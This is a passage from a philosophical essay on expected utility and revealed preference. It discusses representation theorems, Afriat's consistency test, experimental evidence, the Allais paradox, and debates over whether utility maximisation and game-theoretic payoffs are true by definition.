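The woman in the café knew the chances of each drink. Ramsey had already found a method that does not need known chances. It starts with a statement whose truth does not matter to the person, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose a bet gives the woman tea if the statement is true and water if it is false, and she is indifferent between this bet and one with the drinks swapped. Then she must think the statement as likely to be true as false, or she would prefer the bet that gives her tea in the likelier case. We can therefore use bets on this statement in place of a fair coin to measure her utilities, and then use her utilities to work out her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between a coffee and a bet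 that gives her tea if it rains and water if it doesn't, she must believe to degree 0.7 that it will rain. Leonard Savage published the best-known version of this approach in 1954. These methods also depend on conditions that a person's preferences may fail to meet.

### What the numbers describe

If the woman meets all the conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that she calculates anything before she orders, or that the numbers correspond to something in her mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

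Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head. The blow gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but does not change his preferences, by which they mean his dispositions to act. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he does what will keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, though they no longer describe what he wants. Someone may object that no mind could be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds a psychological assumption that the theorem does not contain. They are right about the theorem, but such a strange case gives little reason to doubt that what people do is usually a fair guide to what they want.

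Buchak separates two disagreements about utility. The first is whether preferences define utility or only help us discover it. The second is whether utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as the strength of a desire or a "perceived amount of satisfaction", or is merely a convenient way to represent preferences. Functionalists think that preferences define utility but that it is still real, because they identify a state of mind by its role in producing other states and behaviour.

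Economists who follow Samuelson usually take preferences to be nothing more than patterns in choice. On this view, saying that the woman prefers tea to coffee means that she would choose tea in certain circumstances when she could have coffee. Beck calls this a narrow kind of behaviourism because it covers only the economist's technical use of the word "preference". An economist who holds this view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean what anyone else would mean.

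What the conditions rule out depends on whether preferences are choices or judgements about which option is better. Completeness holds automatically for choices whenever a person has to choose, but it can fail for judgements, because a person may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people live to sixty. Someone forced to decide would pick one without necessarily thinking it better.

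Behaviourism appeals to economists partly because choices are most of the evidence they have. Philosophers have generally rejected it, and Beck sets out their two main arguments. The first is that we need to know what people believe before we can tell what they prefer. If Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado and swallows a whole spoonful, we might infer that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and we would probably be wrong about what Sam does next. The second is that if a preference is just a choice, it can't cause that choice. Economists often say that someone chose a thing because she preferred it, but on the behaviourist view this means only that she chose it because she chose it, as in the example of the economist at the fruit stall.

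Schwarz finds further differences between choosing and preferring. A person who is indifferent between two things may pick one at random, and a person may learn something from being offered a choice. Suppose someone wants peace in Syria and also wants to be able to play the piano. To measure her utilities, we might need to compare peace with a gamble between peace and the piano. If she learned that she really faced that choice, she could work out that she would get one or the other, and her beliefs would no longer be the ones we set out to study. Schwarz concludes that the methods of Ramsey and von Neumann at best derive utilities from how a person now ranks things, not from what she would choose if offered them.

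Some philosophers have recently defended behaviourism. Johanna Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee for the taste but has tea before an important meeting to keep her nerves down. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to treat "coffee before an important meeting" as a separate option. Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed preferences before they choose. On an ordinary morning the woman wants coffee, and on the day of the meeting she thinks of her nerves. So Thoma argues that the economist's ranking is better understood as a description of the woman's choices than as a state of her mind. Thoma also thinks this reading lets economists avoid taking sides on how the mind works.

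Beck replies that functionalists can avoid this too. They can identify the woman's preference with whatever in her produces the whole pattern of choices, whether or not she is aware of it. He imagines that we have seen her only on ordinary days and have concluded that she always prefers coffee. This conclusion adequately summarises the choices we have seen, but it is wrong about what produces them, because the state that now leads her to drink coffee would lead her to drink tea before a meeting. A behaviourist could answer that preferences also cover what she would choose on days we have not seen, which would make the conclusion wrong on the behaviourist view too. But this does not explain what makes her switch.

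Beck admits that "she preferred it" is a shallow explanation of why someone chose a single cup of coffee. He thinks preferences explain more when one set of them accounts for many choices, because it then rules out many of the ways those choices might have come about. Kate Vredenburgh, by contrast, has argued that even if preferences are only patterns of choice, they can explain choices. She relies on an account of causation on which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Past orders can affect later ones, as when a regular customer orders her usual out of habit. But when we say that someone preferred tea, we normally mean to explain what led her to order it, and we cannot learn that from a list of her other orders.

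The mental reading, on which the utilities in a representation theorem measure how strongly people actually desire things, also has difficulties. If this is a factual claim, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it, because people's preferences regularly violate the theorem's conditions. Saying that the utilities are approximately right does not help much, since other theories predict people's choices better. Economists could instead stipulate that "utility" means whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Evidence about desire could not then refute them, but they would still need some reason to think the numbers had anything to do with desire. Anyone who had utilities in this sense would also maximise them automatically.

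That last statement is a tautology, but the claim that a particular person has utilities in this sense is substantive. If the woman in the café had taken the 0.8 chance of tea, she would have shown that she did not have them. So the theory is not empty, even on the behavioural reading. But utility explains her choices only if it describes some state that helped to produce them, and the theorem gives no evidence of such a state.

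### The place of felt satisfaction

None of the conditions refers to feelings. A person may rank felt satisfaction among other things, as when she prefers a dull evening with peace of mind to an exciting one without it. Felt satisfaction may also be why she ranks tea above coffee. But the proofs also hold for someone who ranks things for other reasons. Schwarz says he got out of bed because his sense of duty was stronger than his desire to stay there. On that account, getting up had the higher utility for him, though he may have enjoyed it much less. Utility therefore corresponds to "want" in the broad sense.

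Even when a person cares about how much she enjoys her drink, her utilities need not measure that enjoyment. Suppose that coffee gives the woman exactly half the pleasure of tea, and water gives her none. Because she dislikes leaving things to chance, she might refuse to swap coffee for a gamble between tea and water unless the chance of tea was at least 0.7. Coffee would then have a utility of 0.7 rather than 0.5.

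Two people can also have the same utilities and very different feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank three holidays, and every lottery between them, in the same way. One thinks of a trip to Cardiff as a dream come true, while the other thinks of it as the best of a bad lot. The theorem allows us to give them identical numbers, so the numbers don't show who would get more out of the trip. Adding up different people's utilities, as John Harsanyi did in a theorem about utilitarianism, requires some other basis for comparing them.

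The dying mother who changed her will can have a utility function too, even though she will not live to see what happens to her son. We could assign 1 to his thriving and 0 to his getting nothing, and ask what chance of his thriving, with nothing otherwise, she would consider as good as a modest but certain income for him. Her answer would give the utility of the modest income, and her other choices could then conflict with it.

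## What choices could contradict the claim that people maximise utility

The woman in the café would have contradicted expected utility theory if she had taken the 0.8 chance of tea. A defender of the theory could still have claimed that she was maximising utility. He could say that she was really choosing between two acts, taking one ticket at 10:05 on Tuesday and taking the other at that same moment. If he assigns a utility of 1 to the act she performed and 0 to every other act open to her, she has maximised utility. He can do the same for whatever she does at 10:06. Acts described this way never recur, so her later choices can't conflict with her earlier ones.

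In an online discussion, one contributor maintained that anybody's behaviour maximises some utility function, even if the function has to include a strong liking for sneezing at a particular second on a particular afternoon. A critic compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. By the same method, the critic said, a rock has a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air. The first contributor replied that he had claimed only that such a function exists. He did not expect the simplest function that fits a person's behaviour to be contrived, because people mostly act for purposes that others can understand.

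The defender was right that the function exists, but it exists for the rock too, so we learn nothing about people from its existence. Another critic objected that a function with no values between 0 and 1 cannot be a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because an even chance of something worth 1 and something worth 0 must be worth 0.5. The objection is correct if a ticket gets its value from its prizes. The defender avoids it by giving the act of taking the ticket a value of its own, but he then gives up the rule for calculating expected utility.

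He could also say that the woman is indifferent between everything. If all her options have the same utility, she maximises it whatever she does. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes a case that is a problem for this reply. Jane has to choose between £10 and a ticket that pays £15,000 if a coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. She cannot decide, and might pick either. Savage's version of expected utility theory can describe her only as indifferent. But Jane is equally unable to decide between the ticket and £10.01. If she is indifferent in both cases, transitivity requires her to be indifferent between £10 and £10.01, but she would rather have the extra penny. Sugden doubts that Jane is irrational. Her desires conflict, and they may not determine what she should do.

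Someone who insisted that people are indifferent between all options would reply that Jane doesn't care about the penny either and just happens to take it. Economists usually rule out this reply by assuming that people prefer more of a good to less.

### Bread and cheese

Choices can contradict the claim only if we describe the options before anyone chooses, and in a way that lets the same option recur. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, explains why this is difficult. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may want his friend to have the banana, or may like taking whatever is on the left, or may care that it is a Monday afternoon in Paris. If we include everything he might care about in the description, no option ever recurs and we cannot infer anything from his choices. Economists often make the claim testable by assuming that people care only about the quantities of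 goods they get. Schwarz objects that people care about much else, so the resulting utilities often misrepresent what they value.

A shopper reveals a preference for basket of goods A over basket B if she buys A when she could have afforded B. If she also buys B when she could have afforded C, she indirectly reveals a preference for A over C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if she has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, she never buys B when A would have cost less.

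By Afriat's theorem, a record of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous utility function that is always higher for more goods fits every purchase in the record (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). So if a shopper's purchases violate the axiom, no such function fits all of them.

Suppose she has 5 euros to spend each week on bread and cheese, and that their prices change from one week to the next.

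| | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 1 | 2 | 1 loaf, 2 cheeses | 5 | 4 |
| Second week | 2 | 1 | 2 loaves, 1 cheese | 5 | 4 |

In the first week she could have bought the second week's basket and spent the remaining euro on another loaf. Writing u(1, 2) for the utility of one loaf and two cheeses, we get

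u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1) > u(2, 1)

In the second week she could have bought the first week's basket and another cheese, so

u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2)

Each basket would need a higher utility than the other, which is impossible. In the first week she may have had guests who loved cheese, or she may like buying whatever is expensive. But these are further claims about her, and we could look for evidence of them.

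People who make many choices nearly always violate the axiom somewhere, so economists also measure how severe the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who satisfies the axiom scores 1. To calculate the index, we suppose that the shopper had only a fraction of her money, and find the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears. With 4 of her 5 euros each week, she could only just have afforded the other basket, so the two baskets could have equal utility and her score is 4/5, or 0.8.

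### Tests on givers, gamblers and shoppers

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used this method to test whether people are consistent when they give money away. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student, and varied what a token was worth to each. In one round, a student divided 60 tokens that were worth one point each if kept and two if given away. A point was worth ten cents. Most students made eight such decisions and the rest made eleven, and the experimenters carried out one decision chosen at random.

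Only 18 students violated any of the axioms that Andreoni and Miller tested, and only three scored below 0.95. If the students had chosen at random, about 78 per cent of those with eight decisions would have violated the axioms, and about 95 per cent of those with eleven. The students were consistent in very different ways. Forty always kept as much as they could, 25 always gave both people the same amount, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them.

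Andreoni and Miller also tested the assumption that more is better. In one session, they fixed how points were divided between each student and a partner, and let the student decide how many cents each point was worth, from zero to ten. A student with 10 points whose partner had 130 could choose ten cents, which gave the student $1 and the partner $13, or choose a lower value, which left both with less. Twenty-three per cent of the students sometimes preferred to have less money. So the assumption can be false, even though economists need it to rule out the possibility that people are indifferent between all options.

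Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that each was equally likely to be the one that paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. The average score was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Silverman (2015), one of the experimenters, reported a median of 0.930, but a tenth of the participants scored 0.676 or less.

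People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier. Among households with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. Choi and colleagues took this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. Chen and colleagues have since found reason to doubt that it is so general. They gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 similar decisions, and compared the results with what the same people had spent on meat and vegetables over two years. People who were consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than others in the supermarket. Part of the explanation may be that wants have more time to change over two years than in one sitting. Chen and colleagues did find that the season affected how consistent people's shopping was.

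Harder tests produce more failures. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, exactly one of which would pay out. Participants knew that one asset had a one-third chance of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds was divided between the other two. Only 20 people's choices perfectly fitted any well-behaved utility function. Nobody's choices perfectly fitted expected utility theory with equal chances for the three assets, though 28.6 per cent of participants scored above 0.9 on that test.

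Some choices in such an experiment satisfy Afriat's axiom but contradict expected utility theory. Suppose a woman buys more of the asset with a known one-third chance of paying than of a cheaper asset whose chance is unknown. If she maximises expected utility, she must think the cheaper asset has less than a one-third chance of paying. Now suppose the two assets with unknown chances swap prices, and she again buys more of the known asset than of the other unknown one, which is now cheaper. She must think that this asset has less than a one-third chance too. But the two unknown chances add up to two-thirds, so they cannot both be less than one-third. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known choices of this kind in 1961, and economists usually attribute them to a dislike of unknown chances.

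Once we describe the options in this way, people's choices can contradict the claim that they maximise utility. In the more demanding experiments, most people do not maximise utility exactly, but many of them roughly do.

### Why consistent people do what they do

A perfect score does not reveal a person's motives. The students who always split the money equally behaved as if they were maximising the smaller of the two payments. They may have cared about fairness, wanted to avoid feeling guilty, or followed a rule they had learned as children. Any of these motives would produce the same 25 perfect records, so the records neither support nor refute the claim that people act only for their own satisfaction.

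Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give two examples in which consistent choices are misleading. In the first, an employer choosing between job candidates always takes the top file from an alphabetical pile and never reads any of them. Someone who saw only the names he chose would conclude that he prefers candidate A to candidate B. In the second, a man whose happiness we can somehow measure always does what makes him least happy, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, so we can describe him as maximising a utility function, but that function ranks everything in the opposite order from his own desires.

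In a less extreme case, the Dutch experiment, Choi and colleagues found that 29 people put all their points in the same account in almost every round. Someone who always did this would score 1, because his choices maximise the number of points in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, and in many rounds he could have got more points by choosing the other one. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, concludes that consistency is not enough for rationality, since it places almost no limit on what a person may maximise.

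### The Allais choices

Allais's pair of choices contradicts expected utility theory directly. In the usual version, a person first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing
- C: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

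Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain million, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they would rather try for the larger prize. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

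0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

This reverses what her first choice implied, so no utilities fit both choices. She has violated independence, because A and B become C and D if we replace the 89 per cent chance of a million that they share with an 89 per cent chance of nothing.

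A defender may answer that we have described the outcomes badly. If she chooses B and gets nothing, she will know that she could have had a million for certain. We can treat "nothing, after giving up a sure million" as a separate outcome, and suppose that its utility is −2 while an ordinary nothing has a utility of 0. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.2, the expected utilities are:

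- A: 1
- B: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

She now maximises expected utility by choosing A and D, so the contradiction is gone. This may be a good description of her, as many people would feel terrible about losing a sure million. But we picked the −2 to fit her choices. To measure it in the usual way, we would have to offer her tickets with "nothing, after giving up a sure million" as a prize, even in choices where she had no sure million to give up, which is impossible. Sugden makes this objection about regret in general. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern require that people can choose between gambles that combine outcomes in any way we like. A defender who describes an outcome partly by what the person turned down can no longer use those theorems to show that the outcome has a utility.

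### Which differences may count

Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts a simpler example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest would like an apple, but she declines the last one on the table because she doesn't want to seem greedy. If there were more, she would take one. Her choices are inconsistent if we describe her options as "an apple" and "no apple", but consistent if we distinguish "the last apple" from "one apple of several". Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

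It seems obviously right to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of several. But if we may draw a new distinction whenever someone's choices conflict, we end up like the defender in the café, who treats every act at every moment as a different option. John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other because of how they differ. We can rationally care whether we take the last apple, since that may leave another guest without one. Broome's rule excludes the contrived utility function because it is not rational to care, for its own sake, whether one takes a ticket at 10:05 or 10:06.

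The Allais choices are harder to classify. If it is rational to treat winning nothing as worse when one has turned down a sure million, then someone who chooses A and D need not have contradicted the theory. Otherwise, winning nothing is the same outcome in both cases, and her choices are inconsistent. A person who would feel miserable for years about losing the million surely has a reason to treat the outcomes differently, but it is less clear whether the lost opportunity matters apart from the feeling.

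Broome's rule therefore depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, and we cannot get that judgement from a list of someone's preferences. Followers of Hume will find the rule especially hard to accept, because they think that no desire is irrational in itself. An economist who only wants to predict what people do can avoid the judgement by settling the descriptions in advance and testing his predictions. But if a prediction fails, he can't conclude that the person was irrational, because she may have cared about something his descriptions left out.

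### Boland, Caldwell and Sugden

Economists have also argued about the bare claim that everybody maximises something. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) discusses the two best-known arguments that nobody could refute it. Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that we can't verify the claim, because there is no end to the decision-makers we would have to check, and that we can't falsify it either. Even if a man is not maximising his income, his pleasure or anything else we have thought of, he might be maximising one of infinitely many other things. Boland called such a claim metaphysical and denied that it was a tautology. McRae's *The Principles of Economics*, a review of one of Boland's later books, reports that Boland counted the charge of tautology among the "lies" of his subtitle, *Some Lies My Teachers Told Me*.

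Bruce Caldwell argued in 1983 that the claim that people maximise utility is unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify what they maximise. An economist can also explain choices that violate the axioms of revealed preference by saying that the person's tastes changed or that she learned something between choices.

Dasgupta and colleagues reject both arguments. They answer Boland by imagining a claim with the same structure as his. The claim is that everyone who grows up outside a clinic breathes in, during the first year of life, some pollutant that makes all infants exposed to it bald by the age of twenty-five. There may be infinitely many pollutants to check, but one such person over twenty-five with a full head of hair would refute the claim. They answer Caldwell by pointing out that we can define a maximiser as someone whose choices all fit one fixed ranking of the options, whatever the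 ranking is based on. Someone whose tastes changed would then not be a maximiser, so a change of taste would not rescue the claim that people maximise utility. But they still think an outside observer could never establish from people's choices alone whether those people meet the definition.

Much of this dispute depends on what "something" may include. If it includes any function of acts and moments, Boland is wrong and the claim is a tautology, because we can construct a suitable function for any behaviour we can describe. If it includes only fixed rankings of baskets in which more is better, the shopper with her bread and cheese is a counterexample. Boland's view is most plausible if "something" means a goal that the person actually has and that produces all of his choices. We can imagine a man who has no such goal and acts on one whim after another, but it is hard to see how a list of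 his choices could prove that he has none.

Sugden argues that the phrase "rational-choice theory" is tautological as used by some economists, who think that the theory only predicts behaviour and that being rational just means being consistent. Any theory of choice describes some pattern, and anyone who behaves as the theory predicts is consistent with that pattern. By this definition, a theory that shoppers always buy whatever is nearest the till would be a theory of rational choice. Its prediction could still be false, so only the word "rational" adds nothing. Sugden is interested in a theory of how people ought to choose, which predicts their behaviour only so far as they tend to choose as they ought. Someone could understand such a theory and still deny that people ought to choose that way, or that they usually do.

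## Payoffs in game theory and whether they are true by definition

When the woman in the café ordered a drink, what she got depended only on her choice and on chance. Game theory studies situations in which it also depends on what other people choose. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker made up the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists. In the story, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

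In the version Ken Binmore uses, Adam and Eve each choose Dove or Hawk without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Adam's payoff and the second is Eve's.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Eve plays Dove, Adam gets 4 from Hawk and only 3 from Dove. If she plays Hawk, he gets 2 from Hawk and only 1 from Dove. Hawk is his better reply to either move, so he doesn't need to guess which she will make. If p is the probability that she plays Dove, his expected payoffs are:

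- from Hawk: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2
- from Dove: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Hawk is better by 1 whatever p is. The same reasoning applies to Eve. If both play Hawk, each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had played Dove.

Many people have looked for a mistake in this argument. In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) mentions one attempt, which he traces to Kant. It claims that rational players would both choose Dove because that would be the best thing for everybody to choose. But Adam can choose only his own move. Binmore thinks the critics have misunderstood what the payoff numbers mean.

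### Where the payoffs come from

The philosopher Aki Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes Binmore's main statements of his position. In *Playing Fair* (1994), Binmore wrote that modern utility theory "makes tautology of the fact" that a person chooses the action with the higher payoff, because it defines an action's payoff as higher than another's if the person chooses that action when both are available.

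To fill in Adam's payoffs, we ask what he would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If he would play Hawk, we give him a larger number for playing Hawk against Dove than for playing Dove against Dove. Then we ask what he would do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk, and fill in his payoffs against Hawk in the same way. These are one-person decisions, because Eve has nothing left to decide. If Adam would play Hawk in both cases, his choice doesn't depend on what he knows about hers. Binmore concludes that if Adam is consistent, he will also play Hawk when he has to guess what she chose.

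On this account, anyone who says that Adam plays Hawk because it has the higher utility commits the causal utility fallacy, as the economist at the fruit stall did. We gave Hawk the higher utility because Adam would play it. Binmore accepts that a theory built in this way describes what people do without explaining it. Lehtinen agrees that a utility number is not a reason for doing anything, but he thinks the claim about Adam is harmless if it means only that Adam chose what he preferred.

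Some people say that a decent person would play Dove. Binmore answers that if Adam wouldn't play Hawk when he knew that Eve had chosen Dove, then the payoff table is wrong about him and he was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Some critics reply that this makes the argument for Hawk a tautology, which they may therefore ignore. Binmore points out that nobody would ignore 2 + 2 = 4 on those grounds. He is right, but the argument doesn't establish whether the table correctly describes a particular person, which still has to be checked by observation.

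The argument also has a step that is not true by definition. Suppose Adam would play Hawk if he knew Eve's choice, whether it was Hawk or Dove, but plays Dove when he doesn't know it. Perhaps he feels that they are acting together until one of them has moved. His answers to Binmore's two questions put him in a prisoner's dilemma, but he still plays Dove. Binmore would call him inconsistent and refuse to assign him payoffs. Lehtinen replies that playing Dove in this game would be impossible by definition only if it were also true by definition that inconsistent people are never in it. Saying that Adam wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore mean either that he had different preferences or that he had no consistent ones.

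### The same table in dollars

Binmore also sets up the game with money. Adam and Eve each have a pot, from which they can either give the other $2 or take $1 for themselves. If they start with a dollar each, the table above shows how many dollars they end up with.

But dollars are not utilities. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, payoffs represent how the players evaluate what happens, which may include feeling guilty as well as winning money. Binmore himself insists that theorists should put everything that moves the players into the payoffs, including sympathy and what Amartya Sen calls commitment. Suppose that Adam values each of Eve's dollars at a fraction a of one of his own, and that every extra dollar matters to him equally. His utilities are then:

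- both play Dove: 3 + 3a
- he plays Dove and she plays Hawk: 1 + 4a
- he plays Hawk and she plays Dove: 4 + a
- both play Hawk: 2 + 2a

If Eve plays Dove, Dove is better for him when

3 + 3a > 4 + a

and if she plays Hawk, Dove is better for him when

1 + 4a > 2 + 2a

Both conditions reduce to a > ½, because by playing Dove rather than Hawk he gives up one dollar and Eve gets two more. If a is 0.6, his payoff is 4.8 from Dove and 4.6 from Hawk when Eve plays Dove, and 3.4 from Dove and 3.2 from Hawk when she plays Hawk. Binmore calls a game in which Dove is always the better move the Prisoner's Delight.

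So people can face a prisoner's dilemma in dollars without facing one in utilities. Schwarz makes the same point about a similar game, which he calls a "monetary prisoner dilemma". The tautology implies that Adam will play Hawk if his utilities are 3, 1, 4 and 2, but not that those are his utilities. To find out whether they are, we have to know how much he cares about Eve's money.

Players who care a good deal about each other can also face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player now chooses between giving the other $3 and taking $2, with no starting dollar. If both value the other's dollars at 0.6 of their own, giving is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to each of them and taking is worth 2, so taking (Hawk) is better whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer that both gave, since each would then have $3 instead of $2.

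With other payoffs, concern for the other player can produce a third kind of game. In one of Binmore's examples, two players compete for something worth 4. Two Doves share it equally, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight and get 1 each. If a brother and sister each count the other's gains at half the value of their own, Hawk is the better reply to Dove, by 4 to 3, but Dove is the better reply to Hawk, by 2 to 1.5. Each sibling's best choice now depends on what the other does, so each has to guess.

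In experiments, the payoffs are nearly always just money. Binmore reports that inexperienced people play Dove slightly more than half the time in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but that after about ten rounds only around 10 per cent still do. If the people who played Dove at first had valued the other person's money more than half as much as their own, they would have had no reason to stop, unless they came to care less about people who took advantage of them. Binmore suggests that they may have been unconsciously following a social norm that suits repeated dealings, and that they learned to play differently. Lehtinen points out that this is as much a psychological hypothesis as the claim that they cared about each other. The decline in Dove play is some evidence for Binmore's hypothesis, but the definition of a payoff does not support it.

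The economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues that experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise their material payoffs, but that nobody could refute the claim that they maximise utility. But a person's earlier choices can fix their utilities, and later choices can then conflict with them, as with the woman in the café. If we have found that Adam's a is 0.6, he should give $2 rather than take $1, but take $2 rather than give $3. If he gives both times, we were wrong about his utilities.

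### What Adam's move in the game cannot show

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that choices alone do not define preferences, and that game theory makes the reason especially clear. Choices "depend on both belief and preference", as Berneman quotes him in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*. His argument counts against the simpler method of skipping the one-person questions and inferring people's payoffs from how they play the game.

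The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two hunters have lost sight of each other while hunting a stag. Each can keep hunting the stag, which works only if the other does too, or go after a hare alone. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 2 to a hunter, a hare is worth 1, and coming home with nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that her partner keeps hunting the stag, doing the same has an expected payoff of 2p, so she will go after the hare if p is less than a half. Someone who saw her come home with a hare might infer that she preferred it to a share of the stag, when in fact she only doubted her partner.

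Hausman considers whether payoffs could include the players' beliefs about what the others will do. The hunter's choice would then follow directly from her payoffs. But Hausman objects, as Beckmann (2005) reports in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, that this would make prediction trivial. Game theory is meant for working out what each player can expect of the other, and here the theorist would have to know that before writing down the game. Lehtinen makes a similar objection to defining payoffs by the moves people make in the game. The theorist would then already know how the game ended and have nothing left to analyse.

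A game also needs payoffs for outcomes that never happen. Lehtinen recounts Hausman's example, which uses Darcy and Elizabeth from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose, and if he does, Elizabeth decides whether to accept. If he does not propose, each gets 2. If he proposes and she accepts, he gets 3 and she gets 1. If she refuses, he gets 1 and she gets 3. She would refuse, so if he knows this, he will not propose and will get 2 instead of 1.

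An onlooker sees only that Darcy does not propose. This is the equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing plans alone, and Lehtinen argues that if the theory is correct, we can observe only equilibrium play. We therefore never see how Elizabeth would have answered. Darcy's silence might suggest that he would rather stay single than marry her, although his payoff is 3 for marriage and 2 for staying single. He also can never choose between her acceptance and her refusal, because that choice is hers. Lehtinen thinks this is the fundamental difficulty, since players in a game by definition cannot choose for one another.

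Defining payoffs by moves in the game also undermines the usual explanation of why Hawk is better. To give that explanation, we have to say what Adam would get if he played Dove in this game. Beckmann describes an argument by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that this question has no answer on such a strict reading, because if Adam played Dove, he would be in some other game or would have no coherent preferences.

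### Binmore's one-person choices and Lehtinen's reply

Binmore can answer many of these objections by pointing out that his payoffs don't come from moves in the game. In *Game Theory*, he says that we observe what people decide, or would decide, when they are not interacting with anyone, and deduce from this how they will behave when they are. How Adam will play is then a prediction, and he could prove it wrong by playing differently.

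Lehtinen replies that once Adam knows what Eve has chosen, he is no longer in the prisoner's dilemma. He accuses Binmore of changing the game while analysing it, which Binmore had told other theorists not to do. If we may consider choices that the players never face, we could equally ask whether Adam would rather that both played Dove or that both played Hawk, and he would choose Dove for both. Lehtinen uses this example to show that choices outside the game do not by themselves settle what happens in it, not to argue for playing Dove.

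Binmore's two questions do seem more relevant than Lehtinen's, because Adam controls only his own move. He chooses between two gambles on what Eve will do, and if Hawk is better against each of her moves, it is the better gamble at any odds. But this follows only if a move that is better in every case is also better for someone who doesn't know which case he is in. Lehtinen finds that principle very compelling. He adds that Hawk is also the right move if Adam maximises expected utility, an assumption Lehtinen accepts as a useful choice of method. So he has two separate reasons for agreeing that Adam should play Hawk, but he denies that either is a tautology.

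Binmore also needs Lehtinen's question, because his own two questions do not show that the game is a dilemma. Their answers establish that 4 is more than 3 and that 2 is more than 1, but the answers would be the same if Adam's payoffs against Hawk were 6 and 5 instead of 2 and 1. Hawk would still be his better move, but he would prefer both playing Hawk to both playing Dove. To rule this out, we have to know how he compares those two outcomes, and we cannot learn that from any choice he makes in the game.

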